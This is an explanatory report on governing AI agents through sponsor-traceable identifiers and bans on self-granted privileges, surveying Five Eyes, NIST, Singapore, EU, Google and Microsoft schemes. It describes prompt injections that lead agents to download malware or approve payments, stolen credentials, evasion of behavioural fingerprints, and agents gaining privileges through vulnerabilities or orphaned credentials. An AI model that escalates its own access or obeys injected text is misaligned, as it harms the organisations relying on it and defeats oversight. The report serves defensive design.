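# Unique identifiers for AI agents traceable to human sponsors, and limits on autonomous privilege escalation

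## What do the two rules ask for, and who requires them?

An AI agent is a software system, built on an AI model, that takes actions through tools, accounts or other programs with limited human direction. Organisations use agents to answer customers, write and deploy code, manage calendars and respond to security alerts. These tasks require access to other systems, which raises the old security problems of identifying who is making a request and deciding what they may do. Policymakers and engineers often propose two rules together to address these problems. The first requires every agent to carry a unique identifier that can be traced to an accountable human, called its sponsor. The second bars agents from expanding their own access without a human's approval.

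Companies have long applied similar rules to employees, giving each one an individual account and preventing them from approving their own access requests. Both practices are harder to maintain with agents, because an agent can start other agents and choose steps that nobody foresaw when it received its access.

The Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* in May 2026 with its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts. The guidance includes an invented case that shows what each rule is for. A company puts an agent in charge of approving purchases and writing to suppliers. For convenience, it gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and it reviews those permissions only once, at launch. Other agents come to rely on the purchasing agent's output. An intruder then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow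 and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. Because the intruder and the agent are acting through the same account, the logs show only a trusted agent doing its job, and no alarm sounds.

Under the first rule, an investigator could use the identifier in the log to find out which agent approved the payments and reach a person who knows what the agent was for and can have it switched off. It would not identify the intruder, whose actions are logged under the agent's name. The second rule, taken literally, would not have stopped the purchasing agent from rewriting contracts, because the company had given it that access on the first day and the agent never widened it. Only a limit on the original grant would have helped, which is why proposals usually combine the ban on self-escalation with a requirement that agents have minimal access from the start.

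The record gets worse when the agent has no account of its own. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by staff of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says that people now commonly give agents their personal and work credentials. If the purchasing agent had used a manager's login, the log would have listed the agent's payments, the intruder's and the manager's own under the manager's name.

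### The basic terms

An identifier is a value that singles out one agent within some system of names, such as a company directory. It need not be secret, and it proves nothing by itself because anyone can copy it. An agent proves its identity or permissions with a credential, which is a secret, key or token. An API key is a fixed string that a program sends with its requests, and a bearer token works for whoever presents it. NIST staff point out that neither shows who is calling. Organisations often leave these credentials unprotected in configuration files or logs, and a thief who finds one can use it just as the agent could.

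Authentication checks that a caller is who it claims to be, and authorisation determines what that caller may do. The relying service, the system that receives an agent's request and decides whether to honour it, needs both, and either can fail without the other. In the purchasing case, authentication worked, since the requests did come from the company's agent, but authorisation failed because the agent's permissions covered far more than purchasing. The first rule mostly concerns authentication and the records that follow from it, and the second mostly concerns authorisation.

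The sponsor is the named human, or in some systems the group, recorded as accountable for an agent's purpose, access and continued existence. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts in a given task, and may be someone other than the sponsor. For example, if an IT manager sponsors a travel-booking agent and an accountant asks it for a flight, the accountant is the principal. If the agent books the wrong flight, its identifier leads to the manager, and finding the accountant requires a separate record of the request. Security engineers also use "principal" more loosely, for any identity to which a system can grant access, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners do when they recommend that developers build each agent as "a distinct principal".

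Least privilege is the principle that an identity gets only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. The same agencies give two everyday examples of breaching it: a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. How long access lasts matters as much as how broad it is. If a system checks permissions only once, at start-up, and then relies on the stored answer, an intruder can exploit an approval that nobody would give again.

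Least privilege is tedious but feasible for ordinary software, because a payroll program does much the same thing every month. It is harder to apply to agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from NIST, asks industry how to set least privilege for an agent whose necessary actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed", and offers no answer. This unpredictability causes much of the difficulty with the second rule. If nobody can say in advance what an agent will need, it will eventually reach a step that its permissions do not cover, and a person or a system will have to decide whether to grant it more.

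An agent should not decide whether to raise its own permissions, because of the risk of prompt injection. In a prompt injection, an agent follows instructions hidden in material it reads. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent that monitors email and downloads malware because the text of a phishing message persuades it to. Identity checks do not catch this, since the agent still holds the right credential and makes the request itself. If an agent can raise its own permissions, a stranger may be able to persuade it to do so.

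### The human sponsor before AI agents

The practice of making a named person responsible for a machine is older than AI agents. The US government runs a public key infrastructure (PKI), in which trusted authorities issue digital certificates that each tie a cryptographic key to a name. When a certificate names an employee, the authority can check the employee's identity and expect that person to guard the key. A router or web server can't be held responsible for guarding its key and can't report that the key was stolen. Under the Federal PKI Common Policy, the rulebook for these certificates, a certificate that names a device therefore has a human sponsor, who can request its renewal or revocation.

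A 2012 change to the policy let sponsors delegate their duties if they were distant from the device they sponsored or lacked administrative rights on it. In effect, it accepted that the sponsor on record and the person working on the device might be different people.

The device sponsor's powers, as described, concern the certificate. A sponsor can take away a server's means of proving its identity, which is much narrower than being responsible for whatever the server does to a customer. Delegation keeps a named person on record but doesn't guarantee that this person knows much about the machine. Designers of agent systems, including Microsoft, which has built a sponsor role for agents into its identity service, have to decide again what a sponsor is responsible for and how much the sponsor must know about the agent.

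A server may sit in the same rack for years, so a sponsor can know each one, whereas organisations commonly deploy agents that exist only briefly, and some agents start sub-agents to do parts of a task. An agent can also decide partway through a task that it would finish faster with access to another system, such as payroll. Routers and servers don't make such decisions, so the Federal PKI is a precedent for the first rule but offers little guidance on the second.

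### What the instruments ask about identity

Official bodies and expert groups wrote versions of both rules in 2026. The six-agency guidance is the most specific on identity. It recommends that developers give each agent its own cryptographic keys or certificates, and that organisations keep a trusted registry of agents and periodically compare it with the agents actually running. Systems should then deny access to any agent or key that is not in the registry. Otherwise, an unregistered agent would work just as well as a registered one.

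The agencies worry mainly that attackers will steal an agent's keys, which can happen when organisations keep the same keys for long periods, share them among several agents or protect them badly. A thief who uses a stolen key looks like the agent, so the agencies also want both sides of every connection to prove their identity and the agent to produce fresh cryptographic proof before each privileged request. They also want attestation, which is signed evidence that an agent is running the expected, unmodified code.

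The registry binds each agent's identity to "authorised roles", which describe what the agent may do, but it has no compulsory field for a sponsor. An organisation could therefore follow the recommendation fully, and identify each agent reliably, without recording who sponsored it.

NIST staff come closer to the sponsor rule. They want agents to have their own identifiers, credentials and entitlements, tied to the identity of "the user or system operating the agent". But the words "or system" allow an agent to be tied to a program instead of a person. If another program started that one, each record can satisfy the wording without naming a human, and someone would have to trace the whole chain to find one.

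In October 2026, NIST published ten design tenets in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, a post by Booth (2026), two NIST colleagues and a co-author from the research organisation MITRE. According to a trade press article in Biometric Update, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the tenets treat each agent as an accountable identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. They also call for a record of its actions that the agent cannot alter. Tracing an agent to its launcher shows who started it, but a sponsor has a continuing duty. The employee who launched an agent in March may have left the company by June, with the agent still running.

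Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026, which encourages organisations to make humans meaningfully accountable for their agents. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) then produced the second Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities from more than 100 contributors in 13 countries, with a companion report on managing the risks of agents. The first two of the companion report's ten principles are "Least Privilege" and "Traceable Identity". However, the main report lists infrastructure for identifying and authenticating agents among its research priorities, which suggests that the contributors agree on the aim but think the means still need work.

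The means of meeting these rules are most developed inside a single organisation, which controls both its agents and the services they call. Booth and colleagues limit their project to that setting at first, leaving out external agents from untrusted sources. NIST staff explain that consumer agents are harder because a shop or bank has little control over the identity of a customer's agent, and may not be able to tell the agent from the customer if the customer has given it a password. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body, is in the early stages of developing ways to issue agents their own authenticators tied to a user's identity. China's plans for registering agents also bear on the problem of agents from outside an organisation.

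### What the instruments ask about privilege

The closest match to the second rule is a single line in the six-agency guidance. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that developers and vendors prohibit agents from "modifying their own privileges" or delegating authority to another agent without approval. Although the recommendation is general, it appears in a list about managing third-party components, so a reader who checked only the pages on identity or privileges would miss it.

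The rule's wording is also ambiguous. Its final qualification, about grants that lack an expiry timer and a recorded chain, could apply to delegation alone or to self-modification as well. If it applies to both, an agent may change its own privileges as long as the change expires and leaves a record. The qualification more likely applies only to delegation, since the agencies insist elsewhere on human control over risky actions. The ban on self-modification would then be absolute. An organisation adopting the rule should still write it out in its own words.

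Much of that human control appears in other recommendations. The agencies say that system designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval. Agents should not carry out high-impact actions without it, and the agencies suggest checkpoints for system resets, outbound network traffic and the deletion of critical records, among other actions. An agent's request to delete logs should be quarantined until a person has reviewed it. But the agencies accept approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and reserve human approval, in addition to agreement among agents, for those with high stakes. They do not state whether a change of permissions counts as moderate or high stakes. The second rule, as its proponents usually frame it, requires human approval for any widening of access. Under the guidance, an operator who rated a small extension of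 access as moderate could argue that approval by several agents was enough.

The guidance treats restricting an agent's permissions differently from extending them. The agencies recommend mechanisms that restrict permissions automatically, with no person involved, when an agent behaves unexpectedly. They want access to grow in phases, with evaluations to show whether the operator should extend an agent's scope or reduce it. This difference makes sense because a mistaken extension may let an agent do irreversible damage, while a mistaken restriction interrupts some work. High-impact actions should run on credentials issued just in time, and elevated rights should end as soon as the sub-task that needed them does. More generally, the agencies say that organisations should never give agents broad or unrestricted access, and should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

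NIST staff agree with the six agencies about the access an agent should start with. They recommend short-lived, tightly scoped tokens that work only with the intended service. They also warn that strict limits on an agent's permissions may not contain it, because an agent pursuing a goal may gain privileges by exploiting a vulnerability or finding an orphaned credential, one left behind after its owner stopped using it. No setting on the agent's account prevents this, so the organisation has to remove orphaned credentials, including many that have nothing to do with agents.

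NIST's staff have the strongest doubts about human approval itself. They compare it with a known attack on login systems, in which intruders flood a person's phone with sign-in requests until the person taps "approve" to make them stop. An agent that keeps requesting access can train its user to click "allow" in the same way, even if the agent isn't malicious. The log still records a person's name beside each approval, but this no longer shows that the person made a decision.

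This exposes a conflict between the two halves of the privilege rule. An agent that starts with less access will hit limits and ask for more access more often, and frequent requests make each answer a weaker safeguard. Widening the initial grant would reduce the number of requests, but it would also give the agent the kind of access that ruined the purchasing company. Some AI companies are working on a way for the user to approve a plan of action in advance, so that the agent need not stop at each step. That helps when the work is predictable enough to plan. NIST's staff mention a further risk in letting agents ask people questions. An agent may ask its user for a password, and a user who supplies it lets the agent act as that user, outside the limits set for the agent.

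The October tenets cover several of these points. As Biometric Update reports them, they call for an agent's access to be minimal, temporary and revocable, and for humans to be involved "when the stakes rise", which is again a narrower trigger than every increase in access. They also separate what an agent is permitted to do from what it decides to try. This helps protect against prompt injection, which NIST treats as a way for untrusted input to trick an agent into expanding its own reach. If the component that grants permissions takes no instructions from the model, it can refuse a deceived model's request for more access. The tenets also use this separation, along with other measures, to guard against the confused deputy problem, in which someone gets a highly privileged program to do what they lack the privileges to do themselves.

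### Legal force, and who has to answer

Most of these texts are advice. They also differ in whom they address and in whether a particular person must be responsible for each agent.

| Instrument | Legal force | Addressed to | Who must be accountable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-agency guidance (Australian Signals Directorate) | Advisory | Developers, vendors and operators of agents | Organisations, which should assign responsibility; no named sponsor for each agent |
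| Singapore's agentic AI framework | Voluntary | Organisations that deploy agents | People and teams to whom the organisation allocates responsibility |
| Singapore Consensus companion report (Bengio and colleagues) | None; a scientific consensus | Developers, deployers, cloud platforms, open-source projects | Responsibility spread among all of these |
| NIST concept paper (Booth and colleagues) | None; a draft for comment | US agencies, enterprises and technology vendors | Left open; asks how to bind agent identity to human identity |
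| NIST design tenets (Biometric Update) | Advisory | Designers and users of enterprise and consumer agents | Whoever launched the agent |
| EU AI Act, Articles 12 and 13 | Binding | Providers of high-risk AI systems | The provider, normally a company |

None of the six clearly requires a named human for every agent, as the first rule does. The six agencies want organisations to define "legal accountability and risk ownership" in their policies and to assign responsibility for errors, which a company could do by naming a department. There is a case for requiring no more than that, because departments outlast individuals and a single employee rarely controls everything that makes an agent go wrong. Bengio and colleagues stress the second point when they write that no single actor can ensure that agents are reliable, secure and trustworthy. But someone has to take the call when an agent misbehaves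 at night, and naming a department does not identify that person. A sponsor can fill that role without carrying all the blame.

Of these, NIST's project is the most likely to turn general principles into working designs, but it is still at an early stage. It is run by the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that builds demonstrations with commercially available technology. The concept paper was open for comment from 5 February to 2 April 2026 and drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the programme entry for a talk on 10 November that still describes the project as planned. The NCCoE has since released a summary of the comments. In mid-November its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, listed the status as "Soliciting Comments", with feedback now welcome on a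 rolling basis. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that US federal agencies have had to use for AI since an executive order of September 2026.) The planned end product is a practice guide with example implementations and build details. Biometric Update reports that NIST acknowledges current standards and technology do not yet fully meet all ten tenets, so an organisation could not fully comply with them today.

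The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, is the only law in the table. Once its duties for high-risk systems apply, it binds the providers of those systems, a category that includes certain uses in fields such as employment, education and law enforcement. Article 12 requires providers to build these systems so that they can automatically record events over their lifetime, and the records must help people spot risks and monitor how the system operates. Article 13 requires providers to supply instructions for use that include their own identity and contact details. A deployer can therefore find out who made the system and reconstruct some of what it did. Neither article applies to an agent outside the high-risk category.

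Neither article requires a separate identifier for each running agent, or a human sponsor. The closest requirement is in Article 12, which says that logs for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, must identify the people who verified the results. Those people are responsible for checking a particular match, but need not be responsible for the system's access or continued existence. The two articles contain no rule on privilege. The only binding instrument here therefore imposes neither rule in full. Articles 12 and 13 alone would allow a company to run several high-risk agents through one shared account and let them change their own permissions, as long as the logs recorded the required events and the instructions named the maker.

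## What does an agent's identifier name, and how is it checked?

A rule that every agent must carry a unique identifier leaves open what counts as one agent. Suppose a company runs ten identical copies of a customer-service agent, all with permission to edit its customer database, and one wrongly deletes a record. The identifier in the log could name the underlying model, the product, the company's deployment of that product, the copy that sent the request or the conversation that led to it. If it named only the model, product or deployment, an investigator couldn't tell from it which copy was at fault.

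### Levels of identification

| What the identifier names | What an investigator could learn about the deletion | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Which developer's model the agent used, and whether others have reported similar faults | The product, the company and the copy; a great many agents may use the same model |
| The product | The software built around the model, its documentation and its maker | Which of the maker's customers was running it |
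| One customer's deployment | The company that set the agent up and the permissions it granted | Which of the ten copies acted |
| One running copy | The copy, and from there the machine it ran on | Which of its conversations led to the deletion |
| One session | The conversation, and usually the user | Whether the agent passed the step to a sub-agent |
| One sub-agent | The component that sent the request | Who wanted the work done, unless a link leads back to the parent agent |

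The most useful level depends on the cause of the deletion. If the model or the product is faulty, all ten copies share the fault, and a product identifier is enough for the maker to find every other deployment of the same version. If something in a single conversation set off the deletion, only a session identifier can be used to trace it. Precision also matters for stopping an agent, because a company that can identify only the whole deployment has to switch off all ten copies to be sure of stopping one.

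Common identifiers tend to be too coarse to distinguish individual agents. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *IDs for AI Systems* that user accounts separate only the activities of different users. An API token usually identifies a user or a device, and it can't show that the same agent misbehaved on two services.

Finer identifiers put users' privacy at greater risk. Even if an identifier contains nothing about the user, the times and details of a session's activity may reveal who the user is. Outside parties could also record an agent's identifier wherever it appears, much as advertisers use cookies to follow people between websites. Chan and colleagues would therefore attach a user's identity only where the stakes are high, for example when a company connects an AI system to critical infrastructure.

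### The 2024 proposal for instance-level identifiers

*IDs for AI Systems* makes an early case for identifying individual instances. It defines an instance as a context window, which is the text a model has in view, together with the user who started it, so an instance is roughly one chat session. This is narrower than a running copy of a program, and each of the company's ten copies might handle hundreds of instances in a day.

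Chan and colleagues describe an ID as a container for an identifier and a set of attributes. The identifier has two parts, one shared by all instances of a system and one unique to the instance. The attributes are other information that might help someone dealing with the agent. For a first version, they suggest including the system's documentation, a database of past incidents, and links to any instances that created this one or that it created. They model the ID on an aircraft's tail number, which an inspector can use to look up that aircraft's maintenance history.

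In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a user's agent searches many websites for recommendations, then malfunctions and floods discussion forums. Each forum can cancel the agent's API token, but the agent can continue on other sites. If the agent had shown every site the same ID, the deployer (the organisation that runs the AI system for its users) would receive several complaints about one instance and could shut it down. This works only if the deployer responds to complaints.

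An ID is useful only if the person receiving it can check it. An attacker might alter an ID in transit, forge a new one in the deployer's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different instance. Encrypted connections protect against alteration, and a digital signature from the deployer protects against forgery. Neither prevents an attacker from reusing a genuine ID, because its signature remains valid. Chan and colleagues suggest binding the ID to each output with C2PA, a standard for attaching signed statements of origin to digital content. But Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) warn in *International AI Safety Report* that people can remove or forge marks of origin with fairly simple processing. An agent that calls other software can instead prove its identity over the connection itself, which doesn't depend on a mark surviving in the content.

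Even a verified ID may contain wrong information. The signature shows who made the ID, but the recipient must still decide whether to trust that organisation and whether its records are up to date. For example, when the paper appeared, OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating the documentation it published with the first.

Chan and colleagues did not build or test the scheme, and they recommend only limited experiments, mainly where AI systems make large payments or contact people. They would let agents without IDs keep using services, perhaps with a cap on requests. The six-agency guidance, by contrast, would shut out unregistered agents. Excluding them is easier to justify inside one organisation, where the operator can register every legitimate agent, than on the open internet, where many users run agents themselves and have no deployer to issue an ID.

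### From registration to revocation

Engineers had a working method for checking software's identity before AI agents became common. SPIFFE is a set of open specifications for giving an identity to a workload, meaning any running piece of software, and SPIRE is a program that implements them. An AI agent can use both like any other workload, in the following steps.

1. The operator registers the workload. The registration pairs an identifier, called a SPIFFE ID, with facts that SPIRE can check. Identra's *What is SPIFFE?*, a vendor's glossary entry, gives as examples the account under which the program runs, the cloud machine that hosts it and the hash of its program file. A hash is a short value computed from a file, and any change to the file produces a different one.
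2. SPIRE checks the machine. According to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts*, a helper program runs on every machine that hosts registered workloads, and the central server verifies the machine before trusting the helper. (SPIRE calls the helper an "agent", but it involves no AI.)
3. The helper checks the workload. When a program asks for its identity, the helper gets information about it from the machine's operating system and looks for a matching registration. A program that matches none receives no credential. This is the attestation step.
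4. SPIRE issues a credential. It can be a certificate with a matching private key, or a signed token. SPIFFE advises operators to use certificates where they can, because an attacker can intercept a token and reuse it.
5. The workload presents the credential. With a certificate, it also proves to the relying service that it holds the private key, without revealing the key. The service checks that an issuer it trusts signed the certificate, and then decides separately whether to allow the request.
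6. The credential expires. Identra gives SPIRE's default lifetimes as one hour for certificates and five minutes for tokens. To withdraw an identity, the operator deletes the registration, so that the workload can't get a new credential. The old one keeps working until it expires, unless relying services refuse it in the meantime.

Short certificate lifetimes matter because a stolen key defeats the procedure. CNCF's *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment*, from the foundation that hosts both projects, relies on early expiry to limit the damage. But even with a one-hour lifetime, an agent could delete thousands of records before a stolen certificate expired.

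SPIFFE doesn't specify which level an identifier names. According to a technical guide from the vendor Evertrust, operators can put whatever they find useful in the descriptive part of a SPIFFE ID, such as a service account or service name. If the company registers its customer-service agent once and all ten copies match that registration, all ten receive the same SPIFFE ID. The relying service can then confirm that the deletion request came from the customer-service agent, but not which copy sent it. To identify the copy, the company has to register the copies separately or keep its own record of which copy made each request.

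### Google Cloud's identities for agents

Google has built a version of this method for AI agents. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Identity overview*, each agent receives a SPIFFE ID and a 24-hour certificate when an operator deploys it, and Google renews the certificate automatically. The operator grants permissions directly to the SPIFFE ID. Under the older arrangement, several programs could share one service account (an account meant for software), and developers could create long-lived keys for it.

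The main addition is protection against stolen tokens. Google ties each access token to the agent's certificate and accepts it only from the runtime, the hosting environment in which the agent is supposed to run. A thief who copies a token and tries it from another computer gets an error. A signature alone can't prevent this misuse of a genuine credential. The protection doesn't stop an intruder who controls the agent inside its runtime, because requests from there meet the conditions.

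Operators can switch the protection off. Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* strongly discourages this but allows it for unusual cases, such as agents that need to share tokens. Sharing tokens makes their theft more dangerous and makes logs less reliable, because an entry under one agent's identity may describe another agent's action.

Google derives the identifier from the resource that hosts the agent, which is roughly its reserved place on the platform. An operator can create this resource, with its identity and permissions, before adding any agent code. If the operator deletes an agent and deploys a replacement with the same name, code and settings, the replacement gets a new identifier and does not inherit the old permissions. The identifier therefore identifies the hosting resource rather than the software running on it. If the company deployed its ten customer-service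 copies as ten resources, each would have its own identifier in the log. If it deployed one resource and the platform ran ten copies of it to handle demand, they would presumably share one identifier, though Google's two guides don't cover this case.

Deleting an agent leaves its permissions in the access policies as inactive entries until someone removes them. A replacement never inherits the old identifier, so these entries are mostly clutter, but they make it harder for a reviewer to see which agents have access. An operator can use a deny policy, which blocks an identity from particular actions, to cut off a live agent before its certificate expires. Google Cloud's *What's new in IAM* lists allow and deny policies for agent identities as generally available.

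### Where the check works

All of these checks depend on the relying service trusting the issuer, which is easy to arrange inside one company. Evertrust explains that two SPIFFE trust domains, each with its own issuer, have to exchange signed files before a service in one will accept credentials from the other. A supplier that has never made this exchange can't verify the customer-service agent's certificate.

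*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which separate instances within one domain, from global identifiers, which work from anywhere on the internet. It recommends a way to map the global identifier to the local one, so that the agent's home domain can confirm to outsiders that the agent exists. Outsiders wouldn't need to understand the domain's internal naming, but they would have to trust its answer.

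*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, sorts deployments by how much governance the interacting agents share. One organisation may govern all of them, several organisations may share a set of rules, or the agents may meet in an open environment with no central authority. SPIFFE was designed for a single organisation and can extend to partners that agree to exchange keys, but it has no obvious issuer for agents in an open environment. The report lists agent identity standards among the gaps in the infrastructure that other controls depend on.

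### When is it still the same agent?

An agent has no fixed part to identify it by, unlike a person, who cannot be copied, or a router, which keeps its serial number when its software changes. An agent's operator can copy it in seconds, move it to a newer model, rewrite its instructions or fine-tune it (train the model further on new examples). Any of these may change how it behaves. If its identifier stays the same throughout, the record of past incidents may no longer describe the agent, but a new identifier at every update would split its history and help an operator who wanted to leave a bad record behind.

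Chan and colleagues suggest that only some changes should require a new identifier. A saved session keeps its ID when a user reopens it, because its past still affects what it does. If a user asks for a second answer and continues from both, the conversation splits into two branches that no longer affect each other, so each gets its own ID with a link to the original. A fine-tuned system gets a new system identifier linked to the old one. Changing the underlying model also changes the system identifier. The links preserve the history from before each new identifier.

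Google's scheme gives almost the opposite results. A replacement with identical code gets a new identifier, while an operator can add code to an existing resource without changing its identifier. This suits permission management, because the operator always knows which resource holds the permissions. It's less helpful for checking whether the agent that deleted a record in March is the one running today.

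#### Checking again after a change

One answer is to attest the agent again whenever it changes. SPIRE can already do part of this. If the registration includes the hash of the program file, a modified program won't match and can't get a new credential until the operator registers the new version. Registering it requires the operator to acknowledge the change and leaves a history of versions.

The program file may be the least important part of an AI agent, though. Many agents are small programs that send text to a model on another company's computers. If the provider upgrades the model, the agent's behaviour may change considerably while its file and hash stay the same. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of SPIFFE, which can attest which machine or container is running but not which model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Changes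 to instructions and memories that the agent stores outside its program file may also alter its behaviour without changing the hash.

Re-attestation has the most practical experience behind it of these answers, since Identra reports that SPIRE has reached "graduated" status, CNCF's label for mature projects. That experience is good evidence that the system can issue and renew credentials for ordinary software, but it provides little evidence about how often an agent could change in an important way and still pass the check.

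#### Linking short-lived agents to a parent

Sub-agents may finish their work and disappear before anyone looks for them. It is easy to give each one a temporary identifier, but an investigator also needs to know which instance it came from, so Chan and colleagues include links between ancestor and descendant instances.

In the paper's example, a user tells an agent to make fraudulent phone calls, and the agent creates several sub-agents to place the calls, perhaps with different AI companies. The telephone service records each sub-agent's ID with its call. When victims complain, the police ask the AI companies for their logs and follow the links back to the first agent and its user. The paper concedes that the police might find the same person through the sub-agents' internet addresses, so the IDs may only save time.

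The chain is also easy to break. A user could choose a company that doesn't issue IDs, or run the agents on a private computer. Even if the company does issue IDs, a user can paste the text of an old session into a new one, which will have no recorded parent. Companies could look for such cases by comparing what the same user typed into different sessions, but Chan and colleagues consider this invasive and perhaps justified only in high-stakes fields. A link is more reliable if the platform records it when a sub-agent starts, because a compromised parent then can't leave it out. The proposal is also untested on this point, although Chan and colleagues suggest that adding such links would be a simple way to find out whether instance-level identification is useful.

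#### Fingerprints of the model and its behaviour

A third approach is to recognise the agent by its own properties. Ramil and colleagues propose a framework called ABCD, after its four layers: an algorithmic fingerprint, a behavioural fingerprint, a cryptographic identity and a record of delegation. The cryptographic layer provides the identifier, which is derived from the agent's own public key. The agent proves that the identifier belongs to it by signing a challenge with the private key. The two fingerprints are meant to show whether the agent using the key is still what its owner registered.

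The algorithmic fingerprint includes a hash of the model's weights. It can't single out an agent, because all copies of one release have the same hash, so the framework classes it as a "partial identifier". In the deletion case it would match all ten copies. An outsider also can't easily check it once the agent is running, because owners generally keep their weights private and the framework leaves out the special hardware that might prove which weights are in use. If an owner registers one model and later switches to another, the registered hash will no longer match the model in use.

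The behavioural fingerprint is supposed to catch that switch. The system measures the agent over a period, for example its response time or how often it refuses requests, and compares each measurement with a baseline. It raises an alert if, for at least one measure,

|observed value − baseline value| > tolerance.

In the paper's worked example, a trading agent normally responds in 200 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 15. The tolerance is three standard deviations, or 45 milliseconds, so a response time of 230 milliseconds would pass. When the system observes a response time of 280 milliseconds, a difference of 80, it alerts the owner.

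Ramil and colleagues prove that the check detects any model swap that moves a monitored measure beyond its tolerance. This follows almost directly from the rule. The difficult question is how many real swaps would have that effect, which they call an empirical matter. A careful attacker could choose a replacement that responds at the same speed and refuses equally often but behaves differently in the few cases that matter. A slow network could also trigger an alert about an unchanged agent. Measuring over a longer period reduces false alarms but gives a swapped model more time to act. Monitoring more kinds of behaviour would make evasion harder but would reveal more about how the agent works, which a trading firm may not want its competitors to see.

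The paper offers proofs and a worked example with invented numbers, but no experiments. Until someone measures how often such checks miss real swaps and raise false alarms, a behavioural fingerprint is better treated as a reason to investigate than as proof of identity. A fingerprint also wouldn't help find the copy that deleted the record, since ten identical copies doing the same work should behave much alike.

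### What a valid identifier does not prove

Suppose each of the company's ten copies has its own identifier, a fresh certificate and a token that works only in its runtime, and the log shows that the seventh copy deleted the record. The company can be fairly confident that the request came from the seventh copy's runtime, but it can't rule out outside control of the agent. A prompt injection leaves the agent's credential valid, and attestation doesn't catch it either, because the program file stays the same.

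Chan and colleagues describe one possible remedy, in which an auditor or the deployer could inspect a running agent's history for prompt injections and add a certificate to its ID if there were none to be found. The auditor would have to read everything the agent had seen, including private material, and could find only the attacks it knew how to recognise. The agent might also read a malicious message soon after the inspection, and the certificate would not reflect it.

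Treating identifiers as conclusive could harm innocent people. If an attacker acts under someone else's ID, the evidence points to the wrong user, who may lack the money or expertise to show that the system failed. Users might also lend their IDs to others. *IDs for AI Systems* therefore recommends that investigators not rely on an ID as their only evidence.

The identifier also doesn't show why the agent acted. Google's logs show the identities of both the agent and the user when the agent works on a user's behalf, and only the agent's when it acts on its own authority. Either kind of entry would look the same whether the customer had asked for the deletion, a hidden instruction had caused it, or the model had misread an ordinary request. To tell these apart, the company needs a record of what the seventh copy read and did in that session, which it will have only if somebody decided beforehand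 to keep one.

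## Who is the human sponsor, and what are they answerable for?

The sponsor rule makes a named person responsible for at least part of deciding which of an agent's actions to record, what the agent may access and when to switch it off. The sponsor of an AI agent has to judge whether the agent's work still makes sense, whereas device sponsors in the US government's public key infrastructure only had to look after a certificate. Microsoft Entra Agent ID has the fullest working example of the role. It extends Entra, which many companies use to manage their employees' accounts and sign-ins, to AI agents.

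### Blueprints and agent identities

Entra uses a blueprint to define a kind of agent, and an agent identity for each agent of that kind. The blueprint is a reusable template that holds the agent's name, its publisher and the permissions its copies share. The agent identity is the account that one agent uses. In Microsoft's example, a company adds one blueprint for a "Sales Assistant Agent" to its directory, and its sales teams deploy five agents from it, for North America, South America, enterprise customers, smaller businesses and startups. Each agent has its own identifier, so administrators can tell them apart in the logs. Because the agents share a blueprint, an administrator can also disable all five at once or withdraw a permission from all of them.

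The blueprint holds the keys or certificates and uses them to obtain tokens for each agent identity, which has no credentials of its own. An intruder who stole the blueprint's credentials could therefore pose as any of the five agents, and disabling the North American agent would leave the other four exposed.

Some agents don't have their own identity. In Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building agents, the agents in a project share a default identity until a developer publishes them, so one sponsorship record has to cover all the project's unpublished agents.

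### Owners, sponsors and managers

Microsoft divides responsibility for an agent among three roles. Owners are technical administrators. Sponsors are business representatives who answer for the agent's purpose and decide whether it should continue. Managers give an agent a place in the company hierarchy. Microsoft assigns them only to the optional user account that some agents need to use services built for people.

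| | Owner | Sponsor | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can hold the role | A person or a software account | A person or certain kinds of group | A person |
| Whether Microsoft requires one | No | Yes, at the creation of an agent identity or blueprint | No |
| Settings and credentials | Can change them | Cannot change them | Cannot change them |
| Stopping the agent | Can disable it, or delete it permanently | Can disable it, or delete it reversibly | Cannot |
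| Restarting the agent | Can | Cannot | Cannot |
| Further access | Can request it | Can request it | Can request it for the agent's user account |

Since owners are optional and can be software, the sponsor may be the only human on an agent's record. Microsoft lets guest users serve as sponsors, so that person could be a contractor over whom the company has little control once the contract ends.

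Sponsors lost the ability to restart agents only recently. *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), an entry in a log of changes to Microsoft's documentation, shows that until 4 September 2026 sponsors were documented as able to enable agents as well as disable them. A sponsor who switches off the wrong agent now has to ask an owner or administrator to restart it. This is sensible if the agent may be compromised, because a sponsor can stop it on suspicion but usually can't tell whether its credentials are safe to use again. It may also make sponsors hesitate. The head of North American sales might leave a suspicious agent running on a Friday evening if nobody who can restart it will be at work until Monday.

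### Who becomes the sponsor

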